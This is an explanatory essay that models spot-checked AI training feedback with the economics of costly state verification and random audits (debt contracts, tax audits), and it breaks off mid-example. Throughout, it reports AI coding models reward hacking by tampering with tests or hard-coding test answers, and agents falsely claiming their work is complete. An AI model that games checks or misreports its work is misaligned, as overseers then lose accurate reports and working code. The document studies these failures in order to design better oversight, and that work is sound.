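# Random audits and costly state verification as models of spot-checked AI feedback

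## Cheap evaluation of every output and expert review of a few

Costly state verification and random auditing are related branches of economic theory about a party who relies on what someone else does or reports and can learn the truth only by paying for an inspection. A tax office cannot examine every return and an insurer cannot investigate every claim, so each inspects some cases and attaches penalties or rewards to what it finds. AI developers face a similar choice. They train a model on scores from an inexpensive evaluation of every output and can afford careful expert review of only a small share.

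A model that writes computer code might earn a reward of 1 if its code passes a set of automated tests and 0 if it fails. Running the tests might cost $0.01 per output, while paying an experienced programmer to read the code and judge whether it does the job might cost $10. The tests are a cheap check, an inexpensive evaluation that the developer applies to every output. The programmer's reading is an expert review, a more expensive and more accurate evaluation of a few outputs. Machine-learning papers often call the cheap check a "weak verifier" or "proxy reward" and the expert review a "strong verifier" or "gold reward". An expert review counts as an audit when its result changes the reward of the output under review.

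### How a model learns from scores

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities by trial and error. The model receives a prompt, such as the description of a bug, and samples an output. An evaluator gives the output a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. The model in training is usually called the policy, since it acts as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. This cycle often runs for thousands or millions of batches, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

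A raw reward is a poor guide to how much an output's probability should change, because passes on trivial and hard tasks both score 1. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the output's reward minus a baseline. They raise the output's probability if the advantage is positive and lower it if the advantage is negative.

One popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes the baseline from a group of outputs to the same prompt. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the coding model writes eight solutions to one task and five pass. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing solution gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each failing one about −1.29. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning.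 *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that uniform scores have this effect no matter how many of the outputs were wrong.

Many developers also subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. A larger coefficient keeps the model closer to its starting point but limits how far it can change to increase reward. Lambert reports that most training on human preferences still uses the KL penalty, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. They did so partly because they consider rewards from automatic checks harder to exploit, though the record of coding tests gives some reason to doubt this.

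### Why the cheap check errs

Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team rates evaluators on whether they scale, whether they reflect what the user wants, and whether they resist exploitation by the model being trained. Unit tests scale and are fairly hard to fool, but they capture only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges scale and capture more of it, but a stronger model can exploit them. Human experts do well on the other two criteria but don't scale.

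A reward hack is an output that the cheap check accepts and a sound expert review would reject. In the example, it earns 1 and is worth 0. The Qwen team uses the term only for active exploitation, such as looking up the original fix on the internet, and treats gaps in the tests as a separate cause of wrong passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls any accepted but incorrect response a hack, whatever produced it. This broader definition suits a theory of inspection, because the developer gives full reward to worthless code in either case.

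Hacks turn up in real training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined solutions that developers had selected for training an open coding model because the solutions passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 solutions whose code differed from the reference fix and compared their outputs with those of the reference. In 19.4% of cases, the two gave different answers on an input that the task description covered. Many of those differences were harmless, and a language model reviewing them judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these wrong fixes checked for the random seeds used by the test and returned answers from a stored table. The 6.9% is a rough estimate, because no person labelled any case and further model reviews gave figures from 6.4% to 10.5%.

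Reinforcement learning can amplify a small amount of cheating in earlier training data. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a small test environment, built on a number game, in which a model can earn reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the test code. Simple arithmetic is enough to check which it did. When about 1% of the examples in an earlier round of fine-tuning contained cheating, large models were cheating nearly 100% of the time within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, while models without that earlier exposure were not.

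The average reward does not reveal this. Suppose a share *a* of outputs pass the tests, and a share *h* of those are hacks. The average reward is *a*, but the share of correct outputs is *a*(1 − *h*). If training raises *a* from 60% to 80% while *h* grows from 5% to 40%, the average reward rises but the share of correct outputs falls from 57% to 48%. Moya and colleagues show that, in general, correctness falls whenever the loss from a growing *h* outweighs the gain from a growing *a*. They also observed this pattern in a language model. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the passing outputs, so training can reinforce them more as they become more common.

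A developer also cannot find the hacks by studying the training log more closely. Moya and colleagues compare a world where every passing output is correct with one where some are hacks, holding the tests and the training procedure fixed. The prompts, outputs, scores and parameter updates follow the same distribution in both worlds, so no monitor that relies on this record alone can distinguish them. The KL penalty doesn't help either, because it depends only on the policy and the tests. Detecting the hacks therefore requires outside knowledge about correctness.

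The Qwen team did this with a monitor that searched each attempt's command history for suspect behaviour, such as opening the original fix, and lowered the reward when it found any. Across three versions of a standard benchmark of software bugs, the average share of attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor was 28.57% without this penalty and 0.56% with it. The share that passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The evaluation used the same monitor as training, so an attempt that passed by a shortcut the monitor doesn't detect would count as a clean pass.

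### The price of expert attention

Testing a batch of 10,000 outputs costs $100. Expert review of every output adds $100,000, while review of a random 2%, or 200 outputs, adds $2,000. Without any reviews, the developer does not know how many of the passing outputs are hacks.

These prices are realistic in scale. As of 2026, Lambert puts one human preference judgment at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and one AI judgment below $0.01. Careful work on code can cost much more than $10. Rajan cites the maintainers of one coding benchmark, who spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes for each of those 480.

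Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the shortage of expert attention will get worse. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result is the expert's wage times the delay before the truth is known, divided by the expert's experience. The delay may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture investment. Experience speeds up judgment, but if wages rise faster than experience, the best reviewers cost more per verdict. Catalini, Hui and Wu conclude that rationing and sampling are inevitable, because machine output can grow with capital while expert hours cannot.

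The paper adds two reasons why the supply of experts may shrink. Automation removes the junior work through which people gain expertise, and experts' verdicts become data for automating their own jobs. These arguments are theoretical. The paper uses equations chosen for tractability and does not estimate them, and its claim about the best reviewers depends on how wages behave. The weaker claim, that human review cannot keep pace with machine output, needs much less support.

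One remedy is to have another AI model do the expert reviews. The definition of an expert review doesn't require a person, so a long, expensive run of a stronger model with tools could qualify. But Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker which shares the blind spots of the model under review will approve the same mistakes, so measured quality will hold steady while true quality falls. An expensive AI review therefore counts as expert review only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the cheap evaluation.

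### Principal and agent

Economists call the party who sets the rewards the principal. The agent is the party who acts or reports and knows something the principal does not. In the coding example, the developer is the principal and the model has the role of the agent.

A principal may face hidden information, which is a fact the agent knows and the principal doesn't, such as a taxpayer's true income, or hidden action, which is conduct the principal can't observe, such as how carefully an insured driver drives. A tax inspector has to establish whether a report was true, whereas an insurer who suspects carelessness has to reconstruct the driver's behaviour. The accident is weak evidence of carelessness because careful drivers also crash.

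Hidden information and hidden action both occur when a coding model submits a fix. Whether the code works on inputs outside the tests is hidden information, especially if the model adds a note declaring the bug solved. Whether the model repaired the fault or wrote a special case for the test is hidden action. They are hidden only in a mild sense. The developer owns the code and usually has a log of every command, and anyone could have read the stored table of answers that Rajan found, but the developer can't afford to have someone read everything. Both problems can arise without the model knowing, in any rich sense, that its fix is a hack, as long as the quality of its output varies in ways that the check run on every output misses.

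Much of the work that applies this vocabulary to AI concerns hidden action. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang prove that when an evaluation covers only some of an output's qualities, an agent with limited resources will put too little effort into the rest. For the coding model, the neglected qualities might be security or correct behaviour on rare inputs. The proof requires only that the model behaves as if it were maximising a mixture of the evaluator's score and the developer's true aims, which is a modest assumption about a finished model. The proof does not address how a model in training comes to respond to occasional inspections.

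### Three jobs for a review

A developer can buy expert reviews to measure output quality, supply a training signal, or deter violations. Suppose 5% of the coding model's outputs are hacks, or 500 in a batch of 10,000, and expert reviewers make no mistakes.

When the developer uses reviews to measure the hack rate, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the size of the batch. A random sample of 200 outputs should contain about ten hacks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. The same 200 reviews would give nearly the same precision for a batch of a million outputs. Narrowing the margin of error to one percentage point either way takes about 1,800 reviews, which cost $18,000.

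The 200 reviews are much less useful as a training signal. They correct the rewards of about ten hacks, while the other 490 still receive a reward of 1. Averaged over many batches, a hack's reward falls from 1 to 0.98, so training discourages hacking only a fiftieth as strongly as it would under full review. Reaching half the full strength would take 5,000 reviews and cost $50,000. With groups of eight outputs, about 85% of groups contain no reviewed output, so their rewards come from the tests alone. A developer can restore the correct average by dividing each correction by the probability of an audit, but the 9,800 unreviewed outputs still keep their test rewards.

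Using reviews in training also makes them less useful for measurement. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which reports experiments with audits during training, no longer treats the expert score as a neutral evaluator once audits have made it part of the reward, because training has by then pushed the policy to score well on it. A developer who wants both a training signal and an unbiased estimate should set aside a separate evaluation for the estimate.

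Random audits can deter an agent from hacking before any review takes place, but only if the agent knows that audits may happen. The number of reviews needed depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a hack earns 1 on a task where an honest attempt would have failed and earned 0. If an audit that finds a hack takes 50 from the reward, an audit probability of 2% produces an expected penalty of 0.02 × 50 = 1, which cancels the gain. With a penalty of 100, the developer needs half as many reviews, 100 of the 10,000 outputs, at a total cost of $1,000. By the same arithmetic, the case for rare checks and large penalties calls for the largest possible penalty and the fewest reviews. If the developer can take back no more than the reward of 1, it must review all 10,000 outputs to cancel the gain.

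## Costly state verification: paying to learn what the agent already knows

A developer who picks outputs for review at random ignores the model's reports on its own work. A bank uses borrowers' reports to decide whom to check, sending accountants only to those who say they can't pay. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out when a principal should pay to check such a report, and the last three words of the title became the name for this class of problems.

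Townsend wanted to explain why some familiar contracts differ from what economic theory predicts. In theory, people who face risk should agree on payments that vary with whatever happens. But the bonds of a small private firm pay a fixed sum as long as the firm stays solvent, and many insurance policies leave small losses uncovered. Townsend proposed that a payment can depend on an event only if both parties can establish whether it happened, and that doing so costs money.

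### The contract and the report

In the lending version of the model, a borrower runs a project with an uncertain income, and the borrower and the lender both know the odds. Before the income arrives, they sign a contract that sets a payment for every possible income and defines the verification region, the set of incomes that trigger an inspection.

The borrower alone then sees the income, which economists call the state, and makes a report. In Townsend's version, the borrower announces only whether there will be an inspection. *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* (Villamil, 2005) sets out a later version in which the borrower names an income and the lender pays for the inspection. In either version, an inspection reveals the exact income, and the borrower pays the amount the contract sets for that income. Without an inspection, the lender knows only what the borrower reported.

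The borrower's self-interest limits the payments such a contract can collect. Suppose it requires 0.4 from a borrower with an income of 0.6 and 0.5 from a borrower with an income of 0.9, and verifies neither. The richer borrower will report 0.6 and pay 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the lender won't check the report. The payment must therefore be the same for all reports in the unverified region.

Reports in the verification region must carry a payment lower than the fixed payment. If the payment were higher, a borrower who could afford the fixed payment would make it instead and avoid the inspection. When the borrower also pays for the inspection, the payment plus the inspection cost must be less than the fixed payment. Townsend proves that the borrower has no reason to depart from a contract that meets these conditions. The parties also lose nothing by considering only such contracts, since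 they can foresee the outcome of any other contract and write that outcome down instead.

A borrower can therefore pay less than the fixed payment only after verification. Borrowers whose income is below that payment have to ask for relief. Inspecting those who can afford it would use up resources without bringing the lender anything more, so the verification region consists of all incomes below some cutoff. Townsend's borrower also dislikes risk, which is a second reason to verify low incomes, because relief is worth most there. The proof covers a verification cost that grows with the amount of relief, and also a fixed cost if the lender is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about averages.

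This is a debt contract. The borrower either pays the promised sum, or declares bankruptcy, submits to an inspection and pays less. The same mathematics describes an insurance policy with a deductible. The customer pays a fixed premium and files a claim only when the loss exceeds a certain size, and the insurer investigates each claim.

### Why the lender takes everything in default

Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, recast the problem with a risk-neutral borrower and lender who choose the size of the project. They proved that the best contract is what they call the standard debt contract. The borrower repays a fixed amount unless the lender inspects, and the lender inspects exactly when the project's return is less than that amount. After inspecting, the lender takes everything left after the cost of inspection. Attar and Campioni (2002), in *Costly State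 Verification and Debt Contracts*, set out these properties and the steps of the proof.

The last property keeps inspections rare. If the lender leaves anything to a bankrupt borrower, it must recover that amount through a higher promised payment, which puts more borrowers into default. Villamil's sketch of the proof uses this to show that standard debt has the lowest expected cost of verification among contracts that give the lender the same expected repayment. The result changes a little if the borrower is risk-averse, in which case the borrower keeps a constant positive amount in bankruptcy as insurance.

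Costly verification can also reduce investment. Gale and Hellwig show that investment never exceeds the level the parties would choose if both could see the return for free, and that it is strictly lower when costly bankruptcy is possible.

### A worked example

Suppose the borrower's income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An inspection costs the lender 0.1, and the lender must receive 0.3 on average after paying for inspections. Let *D* be the promised payment. A share *D* of borrowers earn less than *D* and hand over all they have, which contributes *D*²/2 to the lender's average. The other 1 − *D* pay *D* each. Inspections cost 0.1 in a share *D* of cases. The lender's average is therefore

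*D*²/2 + *D*(1 − *D*) − 0.1*D* = *D* − *D*²/2 − 0.1*D*.

Setting this equal to 0.3 gives *D* ≈ 0.44, so the lender verifies about 44% of cases. If inspections were free, a promised repayment of about 0.37 would be enough.

Comparing debt with two other contracts that also give the lender 0.3 shows its advantage. In one, the lender lets a bankrupt borrower keep a fifth of the income. In the other, the lender inspects everyone and takes 80% of every income, much as an outside shareholder takes a share of profits.

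| Contract | Cases verified | Average verification cost | Borrower's average income after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debt | 44% | 0.044 | 0.156 |
| Debt that leaves a fifth of income in default | 50% | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 80% share of every income | 100% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The lender can't raise its return indefinitely by asking for a larger repayment. Its average return peaks at 0.405, when the borrower promises 0.9 and the lender inspects in 90% of cases. A lender who needs 0.45 will refuse the loan, although the project earns 0.5 on average.

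### What the result assumes

In this model, inspections are always accurate, and the lender is committed to carrying out every inspection the contract calls for. This commitment is a strong assumption even in the example. When a borrower reports an income of 0.05, the lender spends 0.1 to recover 0.05, although the contract has already made the report truthful. A lender free to reconsider would take the 0.05 and skip the inspection, and borrowers who expected this would start reporting low incomes.

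The model also requires that a given report be either always or never verified. Townsend thought this perhaps the most troublesome restriction, and showed in the same paper that verifying low reports at random can do better. Townsend also considered the account of corporate finance incomplete. The model can't explain why some firms have both debt and publicly traded shares, and Townsend described the paper as a first step.

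### What counts as a report from a model

For the coding model, the state is whether a fix works on inputs that the tests don't cover. An expert review is the verification, and the reward takes the place of the payment. The report is harder to identify. It is a statement that the agent could have made differently while the facts stayed the same, such as a note that the bug is solved, an admission that the fix covers only the tested cases, or a stated confidence of 80%. The test result isn't a report, because the developer observes it directly, and neither is a passing solution submitted without comment. If the training setup collects no reports, the developer can sort outputs only by the outputs themselves, and Townsend's contract lacks the input it requires.

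Coding agents usually describe their work, though not always the part that matters. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five tasks that required them to review a set of files and describe how they had scoped the review. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The final response claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, admitted the gap in 19.6%, and did neither in 27.5%. A developer who checks only explicit claims would miss that last group. One remedy is to require a statement with every output and treat silence as a claim of success.

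A false report is also different from bad work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. They count a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or fail to support it, so some of these claims may have been true. They point out that an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately or successful work wrongly. An expert who reads only the code will not catch misreports.

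Claims about what the agent did are often cheap to verify, because the log records every command. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which a language model compares each claim with the log. It reached 93.06% on a score that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight, about 13 points above the same model with a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. But the log may not show whether code will work on inputs that nobody has tried, so the $10 review is worth paying for when that is the question.

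One review can't prove a stated confidence of 80% wrong, but the developer can still reward honest reporting. If *c* is the stated confidence and *x* is 1 when the code works and 0 when it doesn't, a reward of 1 − (*c* − *x*)² is highest on average when *c* equals the true chance that the code works. The developer has to learn *x* to compute this reward, so every output scored this way needs a review.

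### Why the favourable report is the suspicious one

A lender distrusts a report of low income because the borrower gains from being believed. A developer has the same reason to distrust a model's report that its work is good. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014), several agents want a single prize, and each knows how much the principal would benefit from giving it to them. The principal can check what they say but can't charge them. In the paper's solution, the principal chooses a favoured agent and a threshold. If everyone else reports a value below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the prize without a check. Otherwise the principal checks whoever reports the highest value and gives them the prize only if the report is true.

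Coding agents tend to misreport in the same direction. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents and compared 61 final reports with the builders' own records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none that admitted partial failure. Nine cases are few, but Smyth and colleagues' larger sample is consistent with them. Even if all 366 of their complete reviews came with a claim of completeness, more than half of all such claims would have been false.

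Yang and colleagues found overstated success in 69.3% of another set of 339 misreports. This is weaker evidence that agents overstate success more often than they understate it, because the set contains only claims that a user challenged and the agent then conceded. Few users would challenge a report for understating success.

Agents that admit failure may still have done very poor work. In Smyth and colleagues' tasks, agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8% of the defects planted in the files, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. But the developer doesn't need to pay an expert to learn that the first group's work is unreliable, because those agents have already said so.

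Townsend's argument about unverified reports also applies to AI feedback. If an unchecked claim of success earns more than an unchecked admission of failure, an agent that seeks reward will claim success whether or not it succeeded, and the claim will carry no information. Yang and colleagues cite a model built to simulate software environments that learned during training to add assurances of success to its predicted outputs. This raised its scores from an automated judge without making the predictions more accurate.

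In a mirror image of the debt contract, the developer would give a small fixed reward *r*, without review, for any passing solution that the model labels as a hack. An expert would review every claim of success, and the reward would be 1 if the claim held and 0 if it didn't. With perfect reviews, any *r* above zero means the model earns more by labeling a hack honestly than by claiming success.

Reviewing every claim of success is expensive. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 outputs pass the tests and 500 of those are hacks. Even if the model labels all of them honestly, the developer must review 5,500 claims of success at a cost of $55,000, compared with $60,000 for reviewing every passing output. The developer's costs rise as the model improves, whereas a lender's verification costs fall when borrowers prosper, because the lender inspects failures. The developer can't avoid this as long as each kind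 of report is either always or never verified, because if it stops reviewing claims of success, it will give a reward of 1 to every hack reported as a success.

### When quality depends on what the agent does

Townsend's borrower cannot influence income, which is random, so the contract affects only what the borrower reports and who gets what. Townsend distinguishes this from models of hidden action. Those also partly fit an AI coding model, because training changes both the code it writes and the claims it makes about that code.

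Rewarding a model for admitting failure can therefore make it fail more often. Suppose a hard task needs a long attempt that succeeds 20% of the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does, and the developer deducts 0.15 for the computing time. The model can always fall back on a quick hack, with no further deduction, and receive *r* for labelling it honestly. If *r* is 0.05, the long attempt earns an average of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.09, more than the 0.05 for going straight to the hack. If *r* is 0.3, the long attempt earns 0.29 and the labelled hack earns 0.30. Training would then favour skipping the long attempt, and the developer would get honest reports but no working code.

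The best contract can look quite different when the borrower's effort matters. Attar and Campioni note that in the standard model of hidden effort, without further restrictions, the lender takes the whole return if it falls below a threshold and nothing if it is above. This contract, which resembles a pass-or-fail reward more than a loan, gives the borrower the strongest reason to reach the threshold.

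The developer's aim also differs from the lender's. The lender has to collect 0.3, and debt is the cheapest way to do so. The developer wants a better model. It spends nothing to hand out reward points and has no repayment to collect, so Gale and Hellwig's theorem doesn't identify the best reward scheme for training.

Finally, the borrower knows the income exactly, whereas a model may not know whether its work is good. In one session described by Yang and colleagues, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment, and the agent found this out only after the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, eleven builds that had scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples available to the builder averaged 9.9 on new cases.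 A builder could report the higher score in good faith and still mislead its customer. Rewarding honesty can get a model to report what it has noticed about its work, but the developer still has to pay to find the faults it has missed.

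## Random audits: checking some reports some of the time

Townsend's lender inspects every borrower who reports a low income, although inspecting only some of them at random could also keep borrowers honest. Suppose a tax authority knows that each taxpayer has wealth of either 10 or 100. It wants 10 from the poor and 40 from the rich, and it takes everything from anyone it catches lying in an audit. Only the rich have a reason to lie, because reporting 10 would save them 30 if they weren't audited.

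Let *p* be the probability that the authority audits a report of 10. A rich taxpayer who lies loses 100 with probability *p* and otherwise pays 10, while an honest one pays 40. Lying therefore doesn't pay if

100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) ≥ 40, or *p* ≥ (40 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 1/3.

If the authority audited every report of 10, a liar would lose 100, but a loss of 40 is enough to deter lying. If an audit costs 6, the authority can cut its average spending on each low report from 6 to 2 by auditing only some of them, and still collect the same taxes.

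*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which tries out audits among language models, has a more general version of this condition. An agent gains *V* if a false report goes undetected and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. When true and false reports cost the same to prepare, honesty requires a detection probability of at least *V*/(*V* + *L*). The rich taxpayer stands to gain 30 or lose an extra 60, which again gives a third. If a false report takes more work than a true one, the threshold is lower. (The paper's printed inequality has this last effect the wrong way round, but the payoffs it starts from imply a lower threshold.)

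At an audit rate of exactly one third, a rich taxpayer does equally well by lying or telling the truth, so a cautious authority shouldn't count on honesty. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. In their example, half the agents qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and an agent caught falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. If the audit probability is *p*, a false claim yields 2 − 4*p* on average and an honest one yields 1, so the threshold is one quarter. At that rate everyone may claim 2, which leaves the principal with 0.25 per agent. Just above it everyone is honest, and the principal gets almost 1.875. The principal should therefore audit at a rate slightly above the threshold.

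### Higher payments and fewer audits for higher reports

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out the efficient schemes for many levels of wealth. Their principal and agent care only about average payoffs. The principal chooses an audit probability for each report and the payments before and after an audit, but can never give the agent more than the agent has paid in. Border and Sobel found that wealthier agents pay more before the audit and are less likely to be audited. In general, the audits are random, and honest agents get some money back after an audit. Border and Sobel called these payments "rebates for telling the truth" in a 1985 working paper, *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder*.

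Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, restate the model and give a formula for the audit probabilities. Let *T*(*x*) be the average payment the principal wants from an agent with wealth *x*. The probability of auditing a report *y* is the larger of

(*T*(*x*) − *y*)/(*x* − *y*) and (*T*(*x*) − *T*(*y*))/*x*,

each taken at the richer type *x* that makes it largest, or zero if neither is positive. The first expression is the two-type calculation again. The second applies when the principal returns everything to an honest agent after an audit.

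Adding a middle group with wealth 50, who should pay 30 on average, brings out all of Border and Sobel's results.

| Reported wealth | Average payment if honest | Audit probability | Payment without an audit | Payment after passing an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 30 | 10% | 33.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 0% | 40 | no audits |

The audit rate for the lowest report rises from a third to a half because the middle group has less to lose. Confiscation costs them only 50, so deterring them requires 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) ≥ 30. Only the rich have a reason to falsely report 50, though they would gain little from it, and nobody has a reason to falsely report 100.

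The rebate lets the authority audit only 10% of reports of 50. If it charged the middle group 30 with or without an audit, it would have to audit 14.3% of those reports to deter the rich from reporting 50. With the rebate, it charges 33.3 and returns the whole sum to anyone who passes an audit, so an honest member of the middle group still pays 30 on average. A rich liar never gets the rebate and pays 100 if audited and 33.3 otherwise, for an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 33.3 = 40.

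Kattwinkel and Preusser show that the principal should raise the refund paid after an audit to the maximum the rules allow before leaving any money with people it hasn't audited. This is because a liar can keep money left with unaudited people, but can't collect a refund that is paid only after an audit confirms the report.

Larger rewards can reduce audits further. If the authority could add a bonus of 50 to the full refund, it would need to audit only 6.7% of reports of 50, and a larger bonus would push the rate towards zero. But the authority has to charge honest people more in advance to pay for the bonus. The poor already hand over all they have, so the audit rate for reports of 10 stays at 50% whatever the bonus.

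*Practice Problem* (Rampini, 2007) sets out a version of random auditing for loans in which the lender can pay out any amount. A borrower whose report might trigger an audit keeps something only if the audit takes place. The lender doesn't audit if even the project's worst outcome would cover the repayment. The expected cost of audits never increases when the borrower puts in more of their own money.

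Kattwinkel and Preusser show that an efficient scheme without randomness must collect exactly what a debt contract collects, but a lender who can randomise has other options. Under standard debt, the lender audited 44% of cases when it needed 0.3 on average from incomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the borrower instead pays, on average, three quarters of any income up to about 0.65 and a flat 0.48 on any higher income, Kattwinkel and Preusser's formula requires the lender to audit 75% of reports of zero income, with the rate falling to zero at 0.65. The lender then audits 28% of cases overall and still gets its 0.3, while the borrower's average income after payment rises from 0.156 to 0.172.

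### Rewards for people who dislike risk

In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) studied a principal who wants to redistribute income among taxpayers and can observe an income only at a cost. They showed that, in very general circumstances, the principal should audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers whom the audit finds truthful. This holds even though the reward makes an honest person's tax bill depend on chance, which most people would rather avoid. The same analysis covers an insurer who can check a customer's income.

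A small reward for passing an audit helps because it hurts honest people very little and liars much more. Suppose an insurer pays 100 on each claim, audits a quarter of claims and pays nothing on a false claim that it audits. It then switches to paying 98 on unaudited claims and 106 on claims that pass an audit. An honest claimant still receives 100 on average. For someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, the added risk is as bad as losing about 0.03 for certain. A liar's average payment falls from 75 to 73.5, so the insurer can audit slightly less often.

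Doubling the gamble, to 96 and 112, doubles the liar's loss but roughly quadruples the harm to honest claimants. Risk aversion therefore limits the size of the reward, but there is still a reason to offer one.

In Ahmadzadeh (2026), *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, the principal can tell the agent what to do, but neither can pay the other. When the principal can fully commit to a policy, it also inspects intermediate types at random and rewards those who reported truthfully.

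### A fixed number of audits

The principal in these models can buy as many audits as it likes, whereas many organisations have a fixed number of auditors. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) study a principal who can audit *k* out of *n* agents for free but cannot audit more. Their main example is a regulator handing out free carbon permits. Each firm wants as many permits as possible, while the regulator wants to match permits to the firm's needs, which only the firm knows.

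In the best scheme, the regulator sets a cutoff for each firm. A firm that reports a need below the cutoff receives the cutoff amount without an audit. A firm that reports a greater need enters a pool for random audits, and its chance of being audited rises with its request. If an audit confirms the request, the firm gets everything it asked for. If the audit finds the request false, the firm gets nothing. Firms in the pool that aren't audited may get less than they asked for, so an honest firm benefits from being audited.

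The regulator sets the chance of an audit, *Q*, and the payment without one, *y*, so that a firm has the same expected gain from every false request above the cutoff, *θ*. This means (1 − *Q*)*y* = *θ*. If the expected gain from one false request were lower, the regulator could audit requests of that size less often, or pay more on them when they aren't audited, without tempting anyone to lie.

Brzustowski and Erlanson work through an example with two agents, one audit, and needs that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With their chosen measure of the regulator's loss, the cutoff is about 0.16. An agent who needs 0.3 has a 30% chance of being audited, and receives 0.3 if audited and found honest, or about 0.23 if not audited. Two honest agents with the same need can therefore receive different amounts. Brzustowski and Erlanson concede that this may look unfair but note that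 some people defend lotteries for research grants as a step towards fairness.

Pooling more agents and auditors helps the principal even if *n* and *k* grow in proportion, because the share of agents with large requests becomes more predictable. In the limit, the problem becomes the usual one with a constant price per audit. Brzustowski and Erlanson find that, in this limiting case, random audits give the principal a lower expected loss than the best rule that always or never audits a given report.

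Lying can become self-sustaining when the number of audits is fixed, because more false claims make each claim less likely to be audited. Suppose 1,000 agents face the payments in Das and colleagues' example. If all are honest, 500 claim the higher payment, and 125 audits cover a quarter of them. If all 1,000 claim it, 125 audits cover an eighth, and agents can expect to earn more by lying. Das and colleagues show that everyone claiming the higher payment remains an equilibrium unless the budget exceeds 250 audits, twice the number that would be enough if everyone were honest.

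### Audit cycles

A tax authority deals with the same person year after year and can use past reports to decide when to audit. *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance* (Ravikumar and Zhang, 2011) models a taxpayer who starts with a low income and moves permanently to a high one at a random time. The taxpayer can hide the change and keep paying low taxes. Audits cost money and sometimes produce a false finding that a low income is high.

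The best policy runs in cycles. The authority first guarantees a period without audits. If the taxpayer is still reporting a low income when that period ends, the authority begins to audit at random. An audit that confirms the low income starts a new audit-free period. If the audit wrongly classifies the taxpayer as rich, the authority punishes the taxpayer, who remains subject to random audits.

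The cycles arise because the authority has another way to discourage people from hiding a rise in income. It can make anyone who keeps reporting a low income steadily worse off. But this also hurts people whose incomes really are low, and the harm grows with time while the cost of an audit stays the same, so eventually an audit is worth paying for. Once the audit has confirmed the report, the authority removes the accumulated burden, which leaves the honest taxpayer better off than before the audit.

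An audit-free period is safe in this model partly because a high income is permanent once it arrives, so a later audit can still find it. Ravikumar and Zhang contrast their result with an earlier model in which each period's income is independent of the last. There, the decision to audit doesn't depend on past reports, and if auditing is worthwhile in one period, it is worthwhile in all of them. The coding model's separate tasks are closer to this second case. Reviewing next week's outputs can't correct the rewards for this week's hacks, so any hacks during a guaranteed break from audits would keep their full reward.

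### Bonuses and audit rates for a coding model

Random audits reduce the cost of checking a coding model's claims of success. In the earlier example, reviewing all 5,500 claims cost $55,000, even though the model labelled every hack honestly. Suppose the developer gives a reward of 0.2 for each labelled hack without reviewing it.

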